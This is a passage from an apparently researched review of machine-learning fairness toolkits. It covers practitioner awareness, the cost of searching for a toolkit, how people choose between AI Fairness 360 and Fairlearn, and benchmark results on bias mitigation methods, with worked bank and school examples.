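Toolkits are part of the problem, since several studies found that they did not explain their metrics and methods well enough. The other common explanation is a lack of training, and many of the reviewed papers call for more training at university and at work. Nearly all the papers also describe weak support from employers, which would limit the use of toolkits even among people who understood them.

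Interviews by Boufaied and colleagues suggest how far practice can be from the research literature. When asked which techniques they used to promote fairness, the last 14 of the 26 participants all said, in effect, that they had no formal technique or protocol, and some said that they simply looked at the data. The answers don't show whether the participants had heard of mitigation methods and decided against them, but that seems unlikely, given that so many had begun by confusing fairness with accuracy.

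Generative AI has probably widened the gap. In several studies, practitioners struggled to define a fair output for systems that can produce almost any text and may affect people nobody had in mind. Most of the reviewed studies concern older predictive systems, such as loan models, so it is unclear how well their findings apply to teams that now build on language models.

### Whom the studies reached

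Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers, who are not typical practitioners. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated to address fairness. The researchers asked contacts to pass invitations on to colleagues and advertised the survey on social media and in online groups. Many people declined to be interviewed, often because they feared bad publicity for their employers. Studies that recruit this way probably overstate how much practitioners know.

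Boufaied and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving fairness out of their invitations, but their sample was unusual in other ways. About 102 people expressed interest on LinkedIn, and around 40% of them later declined or stopped replying. The final 26 included seven AI or machine learning researchers and a professor. Several participants worked in computer vision or telecommunications, where unfair treatment of groups may come up less often than in lending or hiring, so people who build loan models might have given better answers.

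Averages also hide differences between countries. Of the 161 papers Deng and colleagues reviewed, 130 include participants from the United States, 62 from the UK or the rest of Europe, and only nine from Asia. Elsewhere they give the US share as 38% instead of 80%, without explaining the difference, but Western participants dominate on either figure. Practitioners in Europe often said they had learned about responsible AI through data protection law. In several studies of Asian practitioners, many technically trained people were enthusiastic about new technology and played down the importance of responsible AI. A worldwide survey might therefore find less awareness than the existing studies suggest.

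Large surveys exist, but they do not show how many practitioners know about fairness toolkits. The review includes one of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, who may know their company's AI policy without knowing what its developers have installed. It describes no survey that asked representative samples of practitioners the same questions about fairness toolkits in different years, so we cannot tell whether the share who have never heard of these toolkits is now closer to a tenth or a half.

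## What makes searching for a toolkit costly?

Practitioners who know that fairness toolkits exist still have to find one that suits their project. They need the right search terms, must pick out the toolkits from many other results, and may have to learn a toolkit before they can tell it is unsuitable. Two studies from 2021 help explain these difficulties, though both describe the toolkits of that time and only one covers the search itself.

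### Eight gaps in the toolkits of 2021

Lee and Singh, whom later writers cite on low awareness, also reported that searching was a problem. They wanted to know whether open-source toolkits were fit for commercial use. In the abstract of the talk *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee (2021) wrote that few had studied this question.

They used their focus group partly to find out which toolkits were well known. After comparing six toolkits feature by feature, they asked interviewees what an ideal toolkit would look like and how well each of the six met their needs. They then used the survey to check the results with more people.

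The six toolkits were AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn, Google's What-If Tool, the University of Chicago's Aequitas, audit-AI from the hiring company pymetrics, and a fairness tool for scikit-learn. Richardson and Gilbert (2021) list them in *A Framework for Fairness*, a review of fairness tools and practitioners' opinions of them.

Even the best-known toolkits differed in ways a newcomer would not guess from their names. In 2021, Aequitas could compare several classification models and chart the differences between groups, but it could not mitigate bias. The What-If Tool could compare at most two models. AI Fairness 360 could mitigate bias but drew no charts of its own. A bank that wanted to chart three candidate loan models and then mitigate bias in the best one would have needed both Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, and would have had to read about all three toolkits to learn this.

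Thirunahari lists eight gaps that Lee and Singh found between the toolkits and practitioners' needs. The second column of this table assigns each gap to the step it affects most.

| Gap | Step |
| --- | --- |
| The search process is not accessible enough | Searching |
| Toolkits take long to learn and give little guidance on choosing metrics | Comparing |
| Toolkits give too much information, or oversimplify complex results | Comparing |
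| Toolkits say little about possible mitigation strategies | Comparing |
| Toolkits cover only part of the model pipeline | Integrating |
| Toolkits are hard to adapt to a particular use | Integrating |
| Toolkits are hard to fit into an existing pipeline | Integrating |
| Non-technical colleagues need the results "translated" | Reporting results |

Only one of the eight gaps is strictly about searching for a toolkit, and the other seven arise after a practitioner has found one. Searching may still be a serious problem, because the list doesn't measure how much time each gap takes. The interviewees had experience with fairness problems, so newcomers probably find searching harder than they did.

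Lee and Singh selected toolkits by popularity, which Thirunahari criticises, so their study provides limited evidence about searching. Their method was reasonable for comparing leading toolkits, but it excluded obscure ones, which are the hardest to find. The interviews could show whether AI Fairness 360 met someone's needs, but not whether a little-known project would have met them better.

### Why a toolkit is slow to rule out

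The gaps under "comparing" and "integrating" can also make a search longer, because a practitioner has to reject some toolkits before finding a suitable one. Suppose, for illustration, that one toolkit in five suits the bank. If the bank examines them in no particular order, it will look at about five to find one that works. This takes less than an hour if the bank can judge each toolkit from ten minutes with the documentation, but a working week if it needs a day to learn each one. A steep learning curve therefore matters even to someone who ends up using only one toolkit.

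Weak guidance on metrics makes the search take longer. Richardson and Gilbert cite earlier reviews that identified 10, 19 and 20 fairness metrics, and conclude that there are too many metrics with too few differences between them. If one toolkit has 20 more metrics than another, a newcomer can't easily tell whether the extra ones are useful or nearly duplicate the rest. One work in the review proposes that researchers introduce a new metric only if it behaves fundamentally differently from existing ones.

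The same toolkit can give practitioners both too much and too little information. Aequitas, for example, can colour each group by whether its disparity passes a set threshold for "fair". With a threshold of 0.80, the bank's adjusted loan model would get the "fair" colour for its disparate impact ratio of 0.83, even though it fails equalized odds. A toolkit that displayed every metric would show this conflict but leave the bank to work out what it meant.

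Richardson and Gilbert describe a simulation that tested ways of showing practitioners many charts without overloading them. A summary list of results worked best when there were many performance metrics, while visual cues worked well when there were only a few. Other researchers have suggested that toolkits filter the results so that alarming ones stand out. But the toolkit's developers would then decide what counts as alarming, and they don't know whether the user is lending money or recommending songs.

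Even good toolkits often need data on a protected attribute such as race, which many practitioners don't have. Some can't legally collect it, and others worry about how the public would react if they used it, even to detect bias. At the bank, a data scientist could spend days on a toolkit before the legal department ruled out using the data it needs.

Fitting a toolkit into existing systems can also take longer than expected. Practitioners in the studies that Richardson and Gilbert reviewed said that academic fairness research did not fit smoothly into industry pipelines and took a lot of energy to implement. These practitioners also found that academic metrics had different aims from their companies' metrics, so translating between the two took extra work.

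Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* describes how the company's researchers and product teams worked together, when fairness toolkits first appeared, to evaluate which ones could work with its recommendation systems. They found that the toolkits needed continued effort to be effective in practice. This is unsurprising, since a recommendation system ranks songs or podcasts for each listener, while much fairness software assumes a decision more like approving or refusing a loan. The paper doesn't name the toolkits or report how long the evaluation took, but it suggests that reading the documentation was not enough.

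### What practitioners asked for

The second study from 2021, *Towards Fairness in Practice*, looked at what practitioners wanted from a toolkit once they had one. Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2021) had 20 machine learning practitioners use fairness toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario, then surveyed and interviewed them. According to Richardson and Gilbert, the toolkits were Aequitas and the What-If Tool.

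The toolkits strongly influenced the participants' decisions, but the researchers concluded that their design and presentation of results needed much improvement. They turned the feedback into a rubric for identifying the critical components of a fairness toolkit, intended to support the development and evaluation of future toolkits.

Richardson and Gilbert list features that practitioners requested in this study and similar ones. They wanted a toolkit that:

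- works with many prediction tasks, types of model and types of data
- both detects and mitigates bias
- can intervene at different stages of development
- works with whatever measures of fairness and performance the team has chosen
- offers several kinds of explanation
- recommends what to do next
- comes with good demonstrations and tutorials

Meeting the first four requests would make searching easier, because a team that found one very broad toolkit could stop looking, but it would also make selection harder. AI Fairness 360 comes close to meeting several of them, and as a result it has a huge number of possible combinations. The request for recommended next steps suggests that practitioners didn't want to make all of those choices alone.

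A practitioner could use the list to screen toolkits, but only part of it is quick to apply. For example, a bank would have to test whether a toolkit's explanations make sense to its loan officers.

The study is weaker evidence about searching than about toolkit design, because the researchers gave participants the toolkits. The participants may also have had similar needs. Richardson's CV lists an internship at Spotify from May to August 2020 that included a user study on how usable and informative fairness technologies were in the workplace. Two of the paper's other authors mentored Richardson there, so this was probably the same study. If all 20 participants worked at Spotify, their requests might differ from those of people who build credit or hiring models.

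In one study that Richardson and Gilbert reviewed, other practitioners asked fairness experts to pool knowledge and resources by domain, so that people in the same industry could find them easily. But few of the software projects in the catalogue by Mim, Zohra and colleagues are made for one industry. Someone at the bank who searched for "credit scoring fairness" might therefore miss a general-purpose toolkit that would work well.

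### Searching GitHub by keyword

The search that Mim, Vares and colleagues ran to compile a list of toolkits gives a rough indication of how much a searcher has to sift through. For their study of how long projects survive, they searched GitHub with 38 terms. Seventeen were general phrases such as "AI bias", "fairness toolkit" and even "ethics". The other 21 referred to particular tools or companies, such as "aif360" and "Microsoft fairness", or were lines of code such as "import fairlearn".

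The team first checked the results by hand, which was time-consuming, and then wrote a script to do the searching. Each search term returned between 300 and 13,200 results. They kept the top ten for each term, because only about the first seven or eight were valid tools for machine learning fairness.

The 13,200 GitHub results are not all fairness tools, because the search covered code, reported issues, commits and proposed changes as well as whole projects. A student exercise that loads Fairlearn could therefore appear in the results for "import fairlearn". The team found new tools mixed in with demonstrations, tutorials and software that connected to an existing toolkit.

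If the bank needs one adequate toolkit, the thousands of search results are mostly not a problem, because GitHub puts several real candidates near the top. The bank could open the first few and ignore the rest. The number of results matters more if the bank wants the best toolkit for its loan model, because a suitable project could be ranked 50th or 5,000th.

Finding most of the toolkits took a lot of work, even for specialists. Ten results for each of 38 search terms makes at least 380 results to sort, including duplicates. Few companies would put that much effort into choosing a toolkit.

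Specialists also have an advantage in choosing search terms. More than half of the 38 terms came from tools or companies that the team already knew to be relevant. A data scientist who has never heard of AI Fairness 360 won't type "aif360" and would have to start with general phrases. Some of these, such as "ethics", could lead to projects that have nothing to do with machine learning.

The number of search results suggests a burden on practitioners but doesn't measure it. The researchers wanted a complete list, whereas a practitioner may be happy with the first toolkit that works and may never search GitHub. Measuring the burden would require recording how many hours practitioners spend looking, which suitable toolkits they miss and how many people give up. Keyword counts and complaints about the search process can't provide that information.

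There is even weaker evidence that searching has become harder as the number of toolkits has grown. Mim, Vares and colleagues write that locating and comparing tools "becomes increasingly complex" as the landscape expands, but they offer this as part of the reason for their study and did not test it. More toolkits could even shorten a search if they made a suitable one more likely to appear among the first results. To find out, researchers would need to compare searches at different times, or give similar practitioners different numbers of toolkits to search.

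### Colleagues and AI assistants

Some practitioners hardly have to search because a colleague does it for them. During the internship, Richardson advised teams across Spotify on algorithmic bias and introduced several of them to new fairness technologies. Those teams may have needed only a meeting to discover a toolkit. A developer at a small lender with no fairness specialist would have to search alone, so the effort of searching probably depends on the employer as well as on the toolkits.

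Practitioners seem to want this kind of help. The requests that Richardson and Gilbert collected included community forums on fairness and dedicated teams inside companies that developers could turn to. Spotify has a core team that develops methods and helps product teams assess possible harms. The company assessed more than a hundred systems in less than a year. It reports that neither the research literature nor commercial tools always answered its questions directly. When nothing suitable exists, a lone developer may keep searching, while a specialist team can recognise the gap and build something itself.

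AI assistants could give more developers something like a specialist colleague. Both 2021 studies predate ChatGPT, so they can't show what difference such assistants make. A data scientist at the bank could describe the loan model in plain words and ask which toolkits would suit it. This might help most with unfamiliar vocabulary, because the data scientist could ask why the model refuses so many people from one group without knowing the term "demographic parity". A coding agent could also install several toolkits and try them on the bank's data, which would make each one quicker and easier to rule out.

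These are possibilities rather than findings about how practitioners search. An assistant could also create problems by recommending the toolkits that people have written about most, or one whose developers stopped maintaining it years ago. The bank could check in a few minutes whether a recommended toolkit is still active, but it would find it much harder to notice that the assistant had left out a better one.

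## How do practitioners choose between toolkits placed in front of them?

Practitioners choosing between two fairness toolkits tend to prefer the one that resembles software they already know, and some then change their own task to suit the toolkit. Most of the evidence comes from two interview studies of AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. In the 2022 think-aloud study, Deng and colleagues watched 11 people try the toolkits for the first time. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 people for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023) and compared newcomers with experienced users.

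### Half an hour with two toolkits

Deng and colleagues asked participants to work on a model for allocating tutoring to students. The participants spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, then wrote code with one of the two. The researchers also ran an anonymous online survey to see whether their findings held more widely. Of 71 respondents, 56 completed at least one section, and some questions had far fewer answers.

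Participants said they preferred Fairlearn partly because it resembles scikit-learn. Someone who uses scikit-learn every day can guess what much of Fairlearn's code does, which is especially useful with only half an hour to work with it. Later, colleagues can also check and maintain the code more easily if they recognise its style. But the resemblance doesn't show that a toolkit contains the right method. A bank that wanted post-processing for calibrated scores would need AI Fairness 360, even if its staff found Fairlearn more familiar.

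Speed mattered too. Of 24 survey respondents, 14 (58%) said they looked for the fastest solution. In the interviews, participants copied code from the toolkits' examples. Programmers do this with all kinds of software, and it is often a good way to learn.

With a fairness toolkit, however, the copied lines can contain decisions about fairness. Code for AI Fairness 360, for example, must state which group is privileged. Suppose the sample code marks the privileged group with a 1, but the bank's file uses 1 for group B. A data scientist who copied the line unchanged would get a demographic parity difference of +0.30 for the unadjusted loan model, not −0.30. The code would run without an error, and the large disadvantage for B would look like a large advantage.

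The counts in this study are more reliable than the percentages, some of which don't match them. The paper gives 14 of 19 respondents as 79%, but it is 74%. It also gives 10 and 11 of 24 as 48% and 52%, which would be right if the total were 21.

A later study, *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), also found that habit influenced whether practitioners used fairness toolkits, although their intention to use one depended mainly on how well they expected it to work.

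### Changing the task to suit the toolkit

Seven participants treated the tutoring task as regression, such as predicting a student's mark. Five of them changed it to classification, such as predicting pass or fail, to suit the toolkits. Balayn and colleagues, describing this and similar studies, say such changes are often inappropriate.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a model predicts students' marks on a scale from 0 to 20, where 10 is a pass. Groups A and B each have two weak students, whose real marks will be 4 and 8. The model predicts every student's mark correctly except for the two weak students in B, for whom it predicts 9 in both cases.

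The model predicts every pass and failure correctly, including both weak students in each group, so a metric that compares error rates would show no gap. But suppose the school has only two tutoring places and gives them to the students with the lowest predicted marks. Both places go to A, so a student in A who will score 8 gets help while the student in B who will score 4 does not. Comparing average errors in the predicted marks would have revealed the problem, because the predictions for the weak students are exactly right in A and three marks too high on average in B.

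Classification is sometimes the right choice. A school that tutors everyone who is likely to fail needs only a yes or no for each student. But the choice should depend on the decision the school has to make, not on the software. Switching to classification may also be unnecessary, since Fairlearn's MetricFrame can compare average errors between groups. A newcomer with half an hour may not learn this, especially if the examples they copy are about classification.

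The same pressure probably exists outside these two toolkits. Far more projects in the GitHub catalogue support classification than regression, so a practitioner with a regression problem can either rule out many candidates or change the problem.

### Deleting the protected attribute

Seven of the 11 participants removed a sensitive feature from the data and thought this made the model fair, an idea researchers call "fairness through unawareness". It is appealing because a person who doesn't know an applicant's race can't deliberately discriminate by race. But a model can reconstruct much of the missing information from other columns, as Kamiran and Calders found with US census data.

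Another invented example shows how this happens. A bank has records of 100 past applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Its staff approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B in every postcode. Most of group A lives in the north of the city, and most of group B lives in the south.

| | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants from A | 80 | 20 |
| Applicants from B | 20 | 80 |
| Approved from A (70%) | 56 | 14 |
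| Approved from B (40%) | 8 | 32 |
| Overall approval rate | 64% | 46% |

The bank deletes the group column and trains a simple model on postcode alone. The model approves an applicant if staff approved more than half of past applicants from that postcode. It approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, or 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap is 60 percentage points, twice the gap in the original decisions, even though the model does not use the group column.

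Deleting the group column did narrow the gap. With that column, the same kind of model would have approved everyone in A and nobody in B. If the two groups had been evenly spread across the city, deletion would have closed the gap, because both postcodes would have had an approval rate of 55%. Deletion works less well the more closely the remaining columns track the protected attribute, and the bank can't tell how closely they do from the model's list of inputs.

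The bank also needs to keep the group column for testing. If it deletes the column from all its files, neither the bank nor a fairness toolkit can calculate the approval rate for each group.

### The reasons experienced users gave

Balayn and colleagues recruited their 30 participants between April and June 2022. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. Everyone began by exploring hospital data to see whether a model could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They could write code or describe what they would do, and the interviewers had code ready for common steps.

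The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of two toolkits, five on each, and did a second task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services. The interviewers waited until after this task to ask the newcomers about problems they had missed, so that the questions wouldn't prompt better answers.

Balayn and colleagues thank by name four bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology who helped with the interviews and wrote theses about them. The theses add detail but are not independent evidence, because they describe the same tasks and essentially the same participants, although one counts 29 interviews.

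The interviewers decided which toolkit each newcomer used, so evidence about choosing comes from the experienced users' accounts of their own decisions. Pandey (2022), in *Comparison of the usage of Fairness Toolkits amongst practitioners*, reports that at least six of ten Fairlearn users liked how it builds on scikit-learn. Only four of the ten said they also knew AI Fairness 360. Three of those four said they would choose whichever toolkit fitted more easily into their current process, and the fourth complained that importing data into AI Fairness 360 was difficult.

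Most of these Fairlearn users had apparently not compared the two leading toolkits. One who had compared them called them "more or less the same" and chose based on the software environment, using Fairlearn in Colab, Google's online programming notebooks, and AI Fairness 360 as a plug-in for a system that requires little coding.

In a supplement to their paper, Balayn and colleagues list the qualities that participants considered when choosing a toolkit. Participants who preferred different toolkits sometimes gave the same reason for their choice.

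| Quality | For Fairlearn | For AI Fairness 360 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit with scikit-learn | Natural for people who use scikit-learn | Works with existing scikit-learn pipelines |
| Documentation | Several participants praised the tutorials | One participant found much more guidance |
| Range | Shows results separately for each group | Offers more mitigation methods |

People can reasonably disagree about documentation, but at least one comparison was factually wrong. A participant described Fairlearn as more limited because it had nothing that affects a model during training, although Agarwal and colleagues' training constraint was one of its main methods. Even people who have heard of both toolkits may therefore choose based on a mistaken idea of what one of them contains.

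Once they had a toolkit, experienced users relied on a small part of it. Six of the ten Fairlearn users in Pandey's thesis said they would use the toolkit's metrics, and between them they named five of the 17 that Pandey counts. Four of the nine AI Fairness 360 users said they would use that toolkit's metrics, and they named four out of more than 71. Three Fairlearn users preferred to calculate metrics in scikit-learn because they were more used to it.

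Convenience also influenced the choice of metric. Noritsyna (2022) reports in *Surfacing Differences in Practices When Building Fair Machine Learning Systems* that many experienced users chose the disparate impact ratio, partly because they could apply it both before and after training. Being usable at both stages does not make the ratio the right measure of unfairness for a hospital. One participant complained that the toolkit "suggests you too much for what you need for production".

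### What a tutorial changed

According to Biedma Nunez (2022), in *Who Cares About Fairness*, none of the ten newcomers knew about fairness metrics before the tutorial. Balayn and colleagues found that after the tutorial, the newcomers began to discuss whether the model's outputs might be unfair, how the metrics traded off against each other and against accuracy, and how to reduce the unfairness. One said the tutorial had shown that "there's bias everywhere".

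The newcomers' choices closely followed what they had just seen. For Fairlearn, the interviewers had demonstrated threshold adjustment and grid search, which trains a series of models with different penalties and selects one. For AI Fairness 360, they had demonstrated reweighing and prejudice remover, an in-processing method. Pandey reports that two of the five Fairlearn newcomers would use a mitigation method, and both mentioned grid search. Three of the five AI Fairness 360 newcomers would use one; two chose reweighing, and the third wanted to use every method in the toolkit.

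Newcomers named only methods that they had just seen in the tutorial. One Fairlearn newcomer called pre-processing the most important stage but chose grid search, which works during training, and didn't mention the pre-processing method that Fairlearn offers. The tutorial's choice of example may have influenced these beginners more than the toolkit's contents did.

Their opinions of metrics changed just as easily. When the interviewers defined demographic parity, everyone who was new to it thought it was a good indicator of fairness. The interviewers then raised Hardt and colleagues' objection that random choices in one group can satisfy it, and everyone thought that nobody should use it to judge fairness. Biedma Nunez doesn't mention giving them the opposing argument, that demographic parity can be useful when past records are unjust. Some might have changed their minds again if they had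 heard it.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the toolkits. All ten newcomers had the tutorial, so there is no comparison with people who did two tasks in a row without it. One participant credited the conversation more than the toolkit, saying the interviewers' questions had pointed them in the right direction.

Pandey found that only three of the ten newcomers changed which problems they noticed in the second task. One of the three improved by identifying sensitive features without being asked, but also started dropping those features and deleting records with missing values. The researchers had designed the data so that both habits would cause problems. Race closely tracked poverty in the second dataset, so dropping race would have left much of the same information in place. Weight was missing mainly for women, so deleting incomplete records would have removed many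 more women than men. After an introduction to fairness, this participant made the same mistake as seven people in the tutoring study.

Another newcomer said the interviewers had corrected this idea by mentioning proxies (columns that stand in for a protected attribute): "just protecting some variables doesn't mean that you have removed completely that bias". Practitioners apparently don't learn this just from knowing a toolkit. Noritsyna concluded that experience with toolkits made less difference to how participants worked than education or a job in ethics and fairness did.

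### Running every metric

Balayn and colleagues also counted the participants who used the toolkits uncritically. These participants ran every metric, then called a model satisfactory if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached particular values.

| Experience with algorithmic fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Some | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Most | 2 of 11 (18%) |

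The paper doesn't define the last two groups, but their sizes match the supplement's counts of participants with up to one year of experience and with two or more years.

The habit seems to become less common with experience, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the first and last rows would appear about 8% of the time. The counts are also uncertain, because the paper reports elsewhere that 70% of the inexperienced participants looked at all the metrics without reflecting on them, which would be seven people, not six.

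A team might sensibly run every metric to look for surprises if it has already decided which results matter. If it decides afterwards, it can choose whichever metric makes its model look best. The supplement lists 11 participants who would run every metric, and four of them also gave a reason for prioritizing some metrics in the case at hand.

Nine participants chose metrics by weighing one kind of error against another. If the hospital's model misses a readmission, a patient might go home without the follow-up they need, while a false alarm might waste a nurse's time. If missed readmissions do more harm, the hospital should compare how often the model misses them in each group. The hospital can decide this before opening a toolkit, and doing so rules out most of the toolkit's metrics.

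Participants who judged metrics by the use case had often learned about fairness from other people. All seven with closer contact with researchers did so, as did all three with experience of interdisciplinary teams, compared with only about half of those who had learned mainly through code. They may have become more critical by talking to others, but people who already take fairness seriously are also more likely to attend workshops and talk to researchers.

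Participants disagreed about whether a large choice of methods helps beginners. One doubted that somebody learning to build models would know which of "17 different mitigation techniques" to use, but thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was making practitioners realise that fairness is difficult and has no standard recipe. Of the participants with more fairness experience, 55% expressed concerns, for example that toolkits could narrow people's thinking or mislead them. Vasilcoiu (2022), in *Closer or even farther from fairness*, warns that practitioners who choose metrics and methods based on unfounded assumptions may blindly optimise for the wrong outcome.

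### Small samples and short sessions

Neither study can show how common these habits are among practitioners in general. Even if Deng and colleagues had drawn their 11 participants at random, the seven who deleted a sensitive feature would be consistent with a true share of about 35% to 85%. For the 14 of 24 who sought the fastest solution, the range would be about 39% to 76%. The participants were volunteers, not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

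The Delft researchers also advertised for participants on the toolkits' own Discord and Slack channels, and Noritsyna reports that several experienced participants had worked for a toolkit's developers. Many experienced participants knew that the interview would be about fairness, so they probably thought about it more than usual. This makes it more striking that some still ran every metric without asking what it meant. But Biedma Nunez lists eight of the 30 participants as students, two of whom also had other roles, so some of the mistakes may reflect general inexperience with machine learning.

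The short sessions probably exaggerated the advantage of familiar software. In half an hour, a newcomer can recognise code that looks like scikit-learn but can't properly compare dozens of metrics. The Delft newcomers had up to two hours, but that included a tutorial and two tasks. They had no time to explore the documentation, so they never saw Fairlearn's warnings about harms its metrics don't capture. With a week, they might have corrected some of their mistakes.

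Experienced users also mentioned familiarity when explaining choices in their own work, so the time limit can't be the only reason participants preferred familiar software. Real projects have deadlines too, and one Delft participant said that a company can't have a new employee spend a week or two learning a toolkit. Deleting an attribute and picking metrics arbitrarily are more likely to be beginners' errors, since the more experienced participants took toolkits at face value less often.

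Both studies offered only two toolkits, so they can't show whether practitioners would have made worse decisions with ten. They also predate ChatGPT. An AI assistant can now convert the bank's data into the format that AI Fairness 360 requires, which makes the toolkit's resemblance to scikit-learn less important. The assistant can also write code for any metric the user names, so a bank that asks for the wrong metric could get a working result faster than before.

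## Why is it hard to tell in advance which intervention will work?

Nobody can reliably tell from a mitigation method's description whether it will work on a particular model. In side-by-side tests, the same method has narrowed a gap on one dataset and widened it on another, and no method has performed best in every test. Practitioners may therefore struggle to choose even when they understand the options. The main result suggesting that the choice could be easier is that a simple post-processing method can match far more complex ones, but this only helps teams that are able to use it.

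### One method, ten splits of the data

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) asked why companies rarely used fairness methods. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody could compare the methods properly, because researchers prepared their data differently and often reported only one or two measures. They built a shared test bed and used it to run four fairness methods, alongside ordinary models, on five datasets about promotion, income, credit and reoffending.

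The researchers randomly split each dataset ten times, using two-thirds of the records for training and one-third for testing. A method's fairness score could change a lot from one split to the next, even though nothing else changed. On the US census income data, one method offered perhaps the best balance between accuracy and fairness to women, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much between splits that the researchers thought it might be a less desirable choice.

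Some of this variation is due to chance. Suppose the bank's loan model approves 80% of the people in group B who would repay, and the test data include 25 such people. The measured approval rate would be 72% or lower, or 88% or higher, nearly half the time. Someone who tested a mitigation method once could easily mistake a difference that large for the method's effect. One of the five datasets covers only 118 firefighters, which leaves about 39 for testing.

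Data preparation also affects how well an intervention performs. One method was consistently more accurate with a common type of classifier when the data recorded race as "white" or "not white" instead of in several categories. *FFB* (2023), a later benchmark of in-processing methods, reports that minor differences in data preparation and splitting can significantly change a model's performance. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) adds that when data are split randomly, the test data tend to share the biases of the training data, so the reported level of fairness can be inaccurate.

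Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness metrics rose and fell together, which makes choosing among them easier. They therefore recommended a small set consisting of error rates for each group and either the ratio or the difference between approval rates. A team that followed this advice could ignore most of the metrics in AI Fairness 360.

### When is a smaller gap worth the lost accuracy?

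A mitigation method that narrows a gap often makes the model less accurate, and it is hard to say how much accuracy is too much to lose. In *Fairea*, Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed as a minimum standard that a method should do better than degrading the model at random.

Fairea takes the original model's decisions and replaces a random 10% of them with whichever outcome is more common in the data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and joins the results with a line. The more decisions it replaces, the less they differ between groups, or between good and bad risks. Once every decision is the same, the gap in approval rates is zero and the model is useless.

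For the bank's unadjusted loan model, repayment is the more common outcome, so the replacement decision is always to approve. On average, the results would be as follows.

| Decisions replaced | Gap in approval rates | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 76% |
| Half | 0.15 | 68% |
| Two-thirds | 0.10 | 65% |
| All | 0 | 60% |

A mitigation method that cuts the gap to 0.10 should therefore keep accuracy above 65%. If it doesn't, the bank could do better by approving people at random. The bank's adjusted model is well above that threshold, with a gap of 0.10 and an accuracy of 81%. It became more accurate because most of the extra people it approved would repay.

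Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied fairness interventions and found them ineffective in 49% of cases. In 15% of cases, the intervention gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than random replacement. In the other 34%, it reduced accuracy and increased bias.

Random replacement is a weak baseline, so a method that beats it isn't necessarily good. Random replacement also doesn't improve fairness on every metric. If the bank approved everyone, it would be wrong about the 30% of A and 50% of B who would default. The gap in error rates would rise from 0.12 to 0.20, so random replacement would make the model less fair by that measure as well as less accurate.

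### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including three members of the Fairea team, ran a much larger comparison in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They tested 17 methods, counting different versions of the same algorithm separately. Fifteen came from AI Fairness 360 and two from software engineering research.

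The team applied the methods to eight tasks, such as predicting income while protecting sex or race, and to seven types of model. They repeated nearly every combination of method, task and model 50 times with new random splits of the data, for a total of about 47,000 runs. They measured predictive performance in 11 ways and fairness in four ways.

On average, the methods significantly reduced predictive performance in 53% of cases and significantly improved fairness in only 46%. How often fairness improved depended heavily on the metric. Gaps in approval rates shrank in 59% of cases, but gaps in error rates did so in only 24%.

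Both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of runs. This figure counts individual runs, including those with tiny changes, so a method that had no real effect might land in this category about a quarter of the time by chance. The differences between methods are more informative. Reweighing made both worse in 12% of runs, while one version of calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method, did so in 68%.

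No method was best in every scenario. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then searches for a model that balances accuracy with fairness, gave the best trade-off most often, in 30% of scenarios. Reweighing did so in only 13%, but it either beat random replacement or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, more than any other method. A team could therefore sensibly start with reweighing, but it would have to test several methods to find the best one for its own model.

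It is hard to predict how well a method will do on one task from its results on another. Optimized pre-processing, which alters both the features and the labels in the training data, gave the best trade-off in 77% of scenarios when the task was to predict reoffending and the protected attribute was sex. It never gave the best trade-off on the income data or on a German credit dataset. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found one useful warning sign: the methods generally did worse when one outcome was much more common than the other, as loan repayment often is.

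Some failures occur simply because the user judges a method by a goal it was not built for. Reject option classification changes borderline decisions to favour the disadvantaged group. When the researchers set it to equalise approval rates and judged it by the gap in approval rates and by accuracy, both got worse in only 1.3% of runs. When they judged the same version by average odds difference and accuracy, both got worse in 22.6%. Practitioners can avoid some bad choices by matching the method to the metric, but that doesn't identify the best matching method.

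### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have not made the results more predictable. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight conventional methods, several of them recent, on six tasks, and averaged each result over four types of model and three random splits. Adversarial debiasing shows how much the results can vary. It trains a second model to guess people's protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the guesses are good.

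| Data and protected attribute | Gap in approval rates, before and after | Equal opportunity gap, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, sex | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.096 → 0.218 |
| Income, race | 0.098 → 0.021 | 0.077 → 0.107 |
| Reoffending, sex | 0.284 → 0.348 | 0.221 → 0.269 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.287 → 0.137 | 0.236 → 0.113 |
| Credit default, sex | 0.021 → 0.008 | 0.011 → 0.007 |
| Credit default, age | 0.053 → 0.018 | 0.030 → 0.007 |

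("Approval" here means the favourable prediction, such as a high income or no reoffending.)

On the income data, the method greatly reduced the gap in approval rates between men and women but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. On the reoffending data, it roughly halved both gaps for race and widened both for sex. The tests for race and sex used the same people, algorithm and types of model, so a team that had tested the method for race and assumed it would also work for sex could have widened the gaps for sex.

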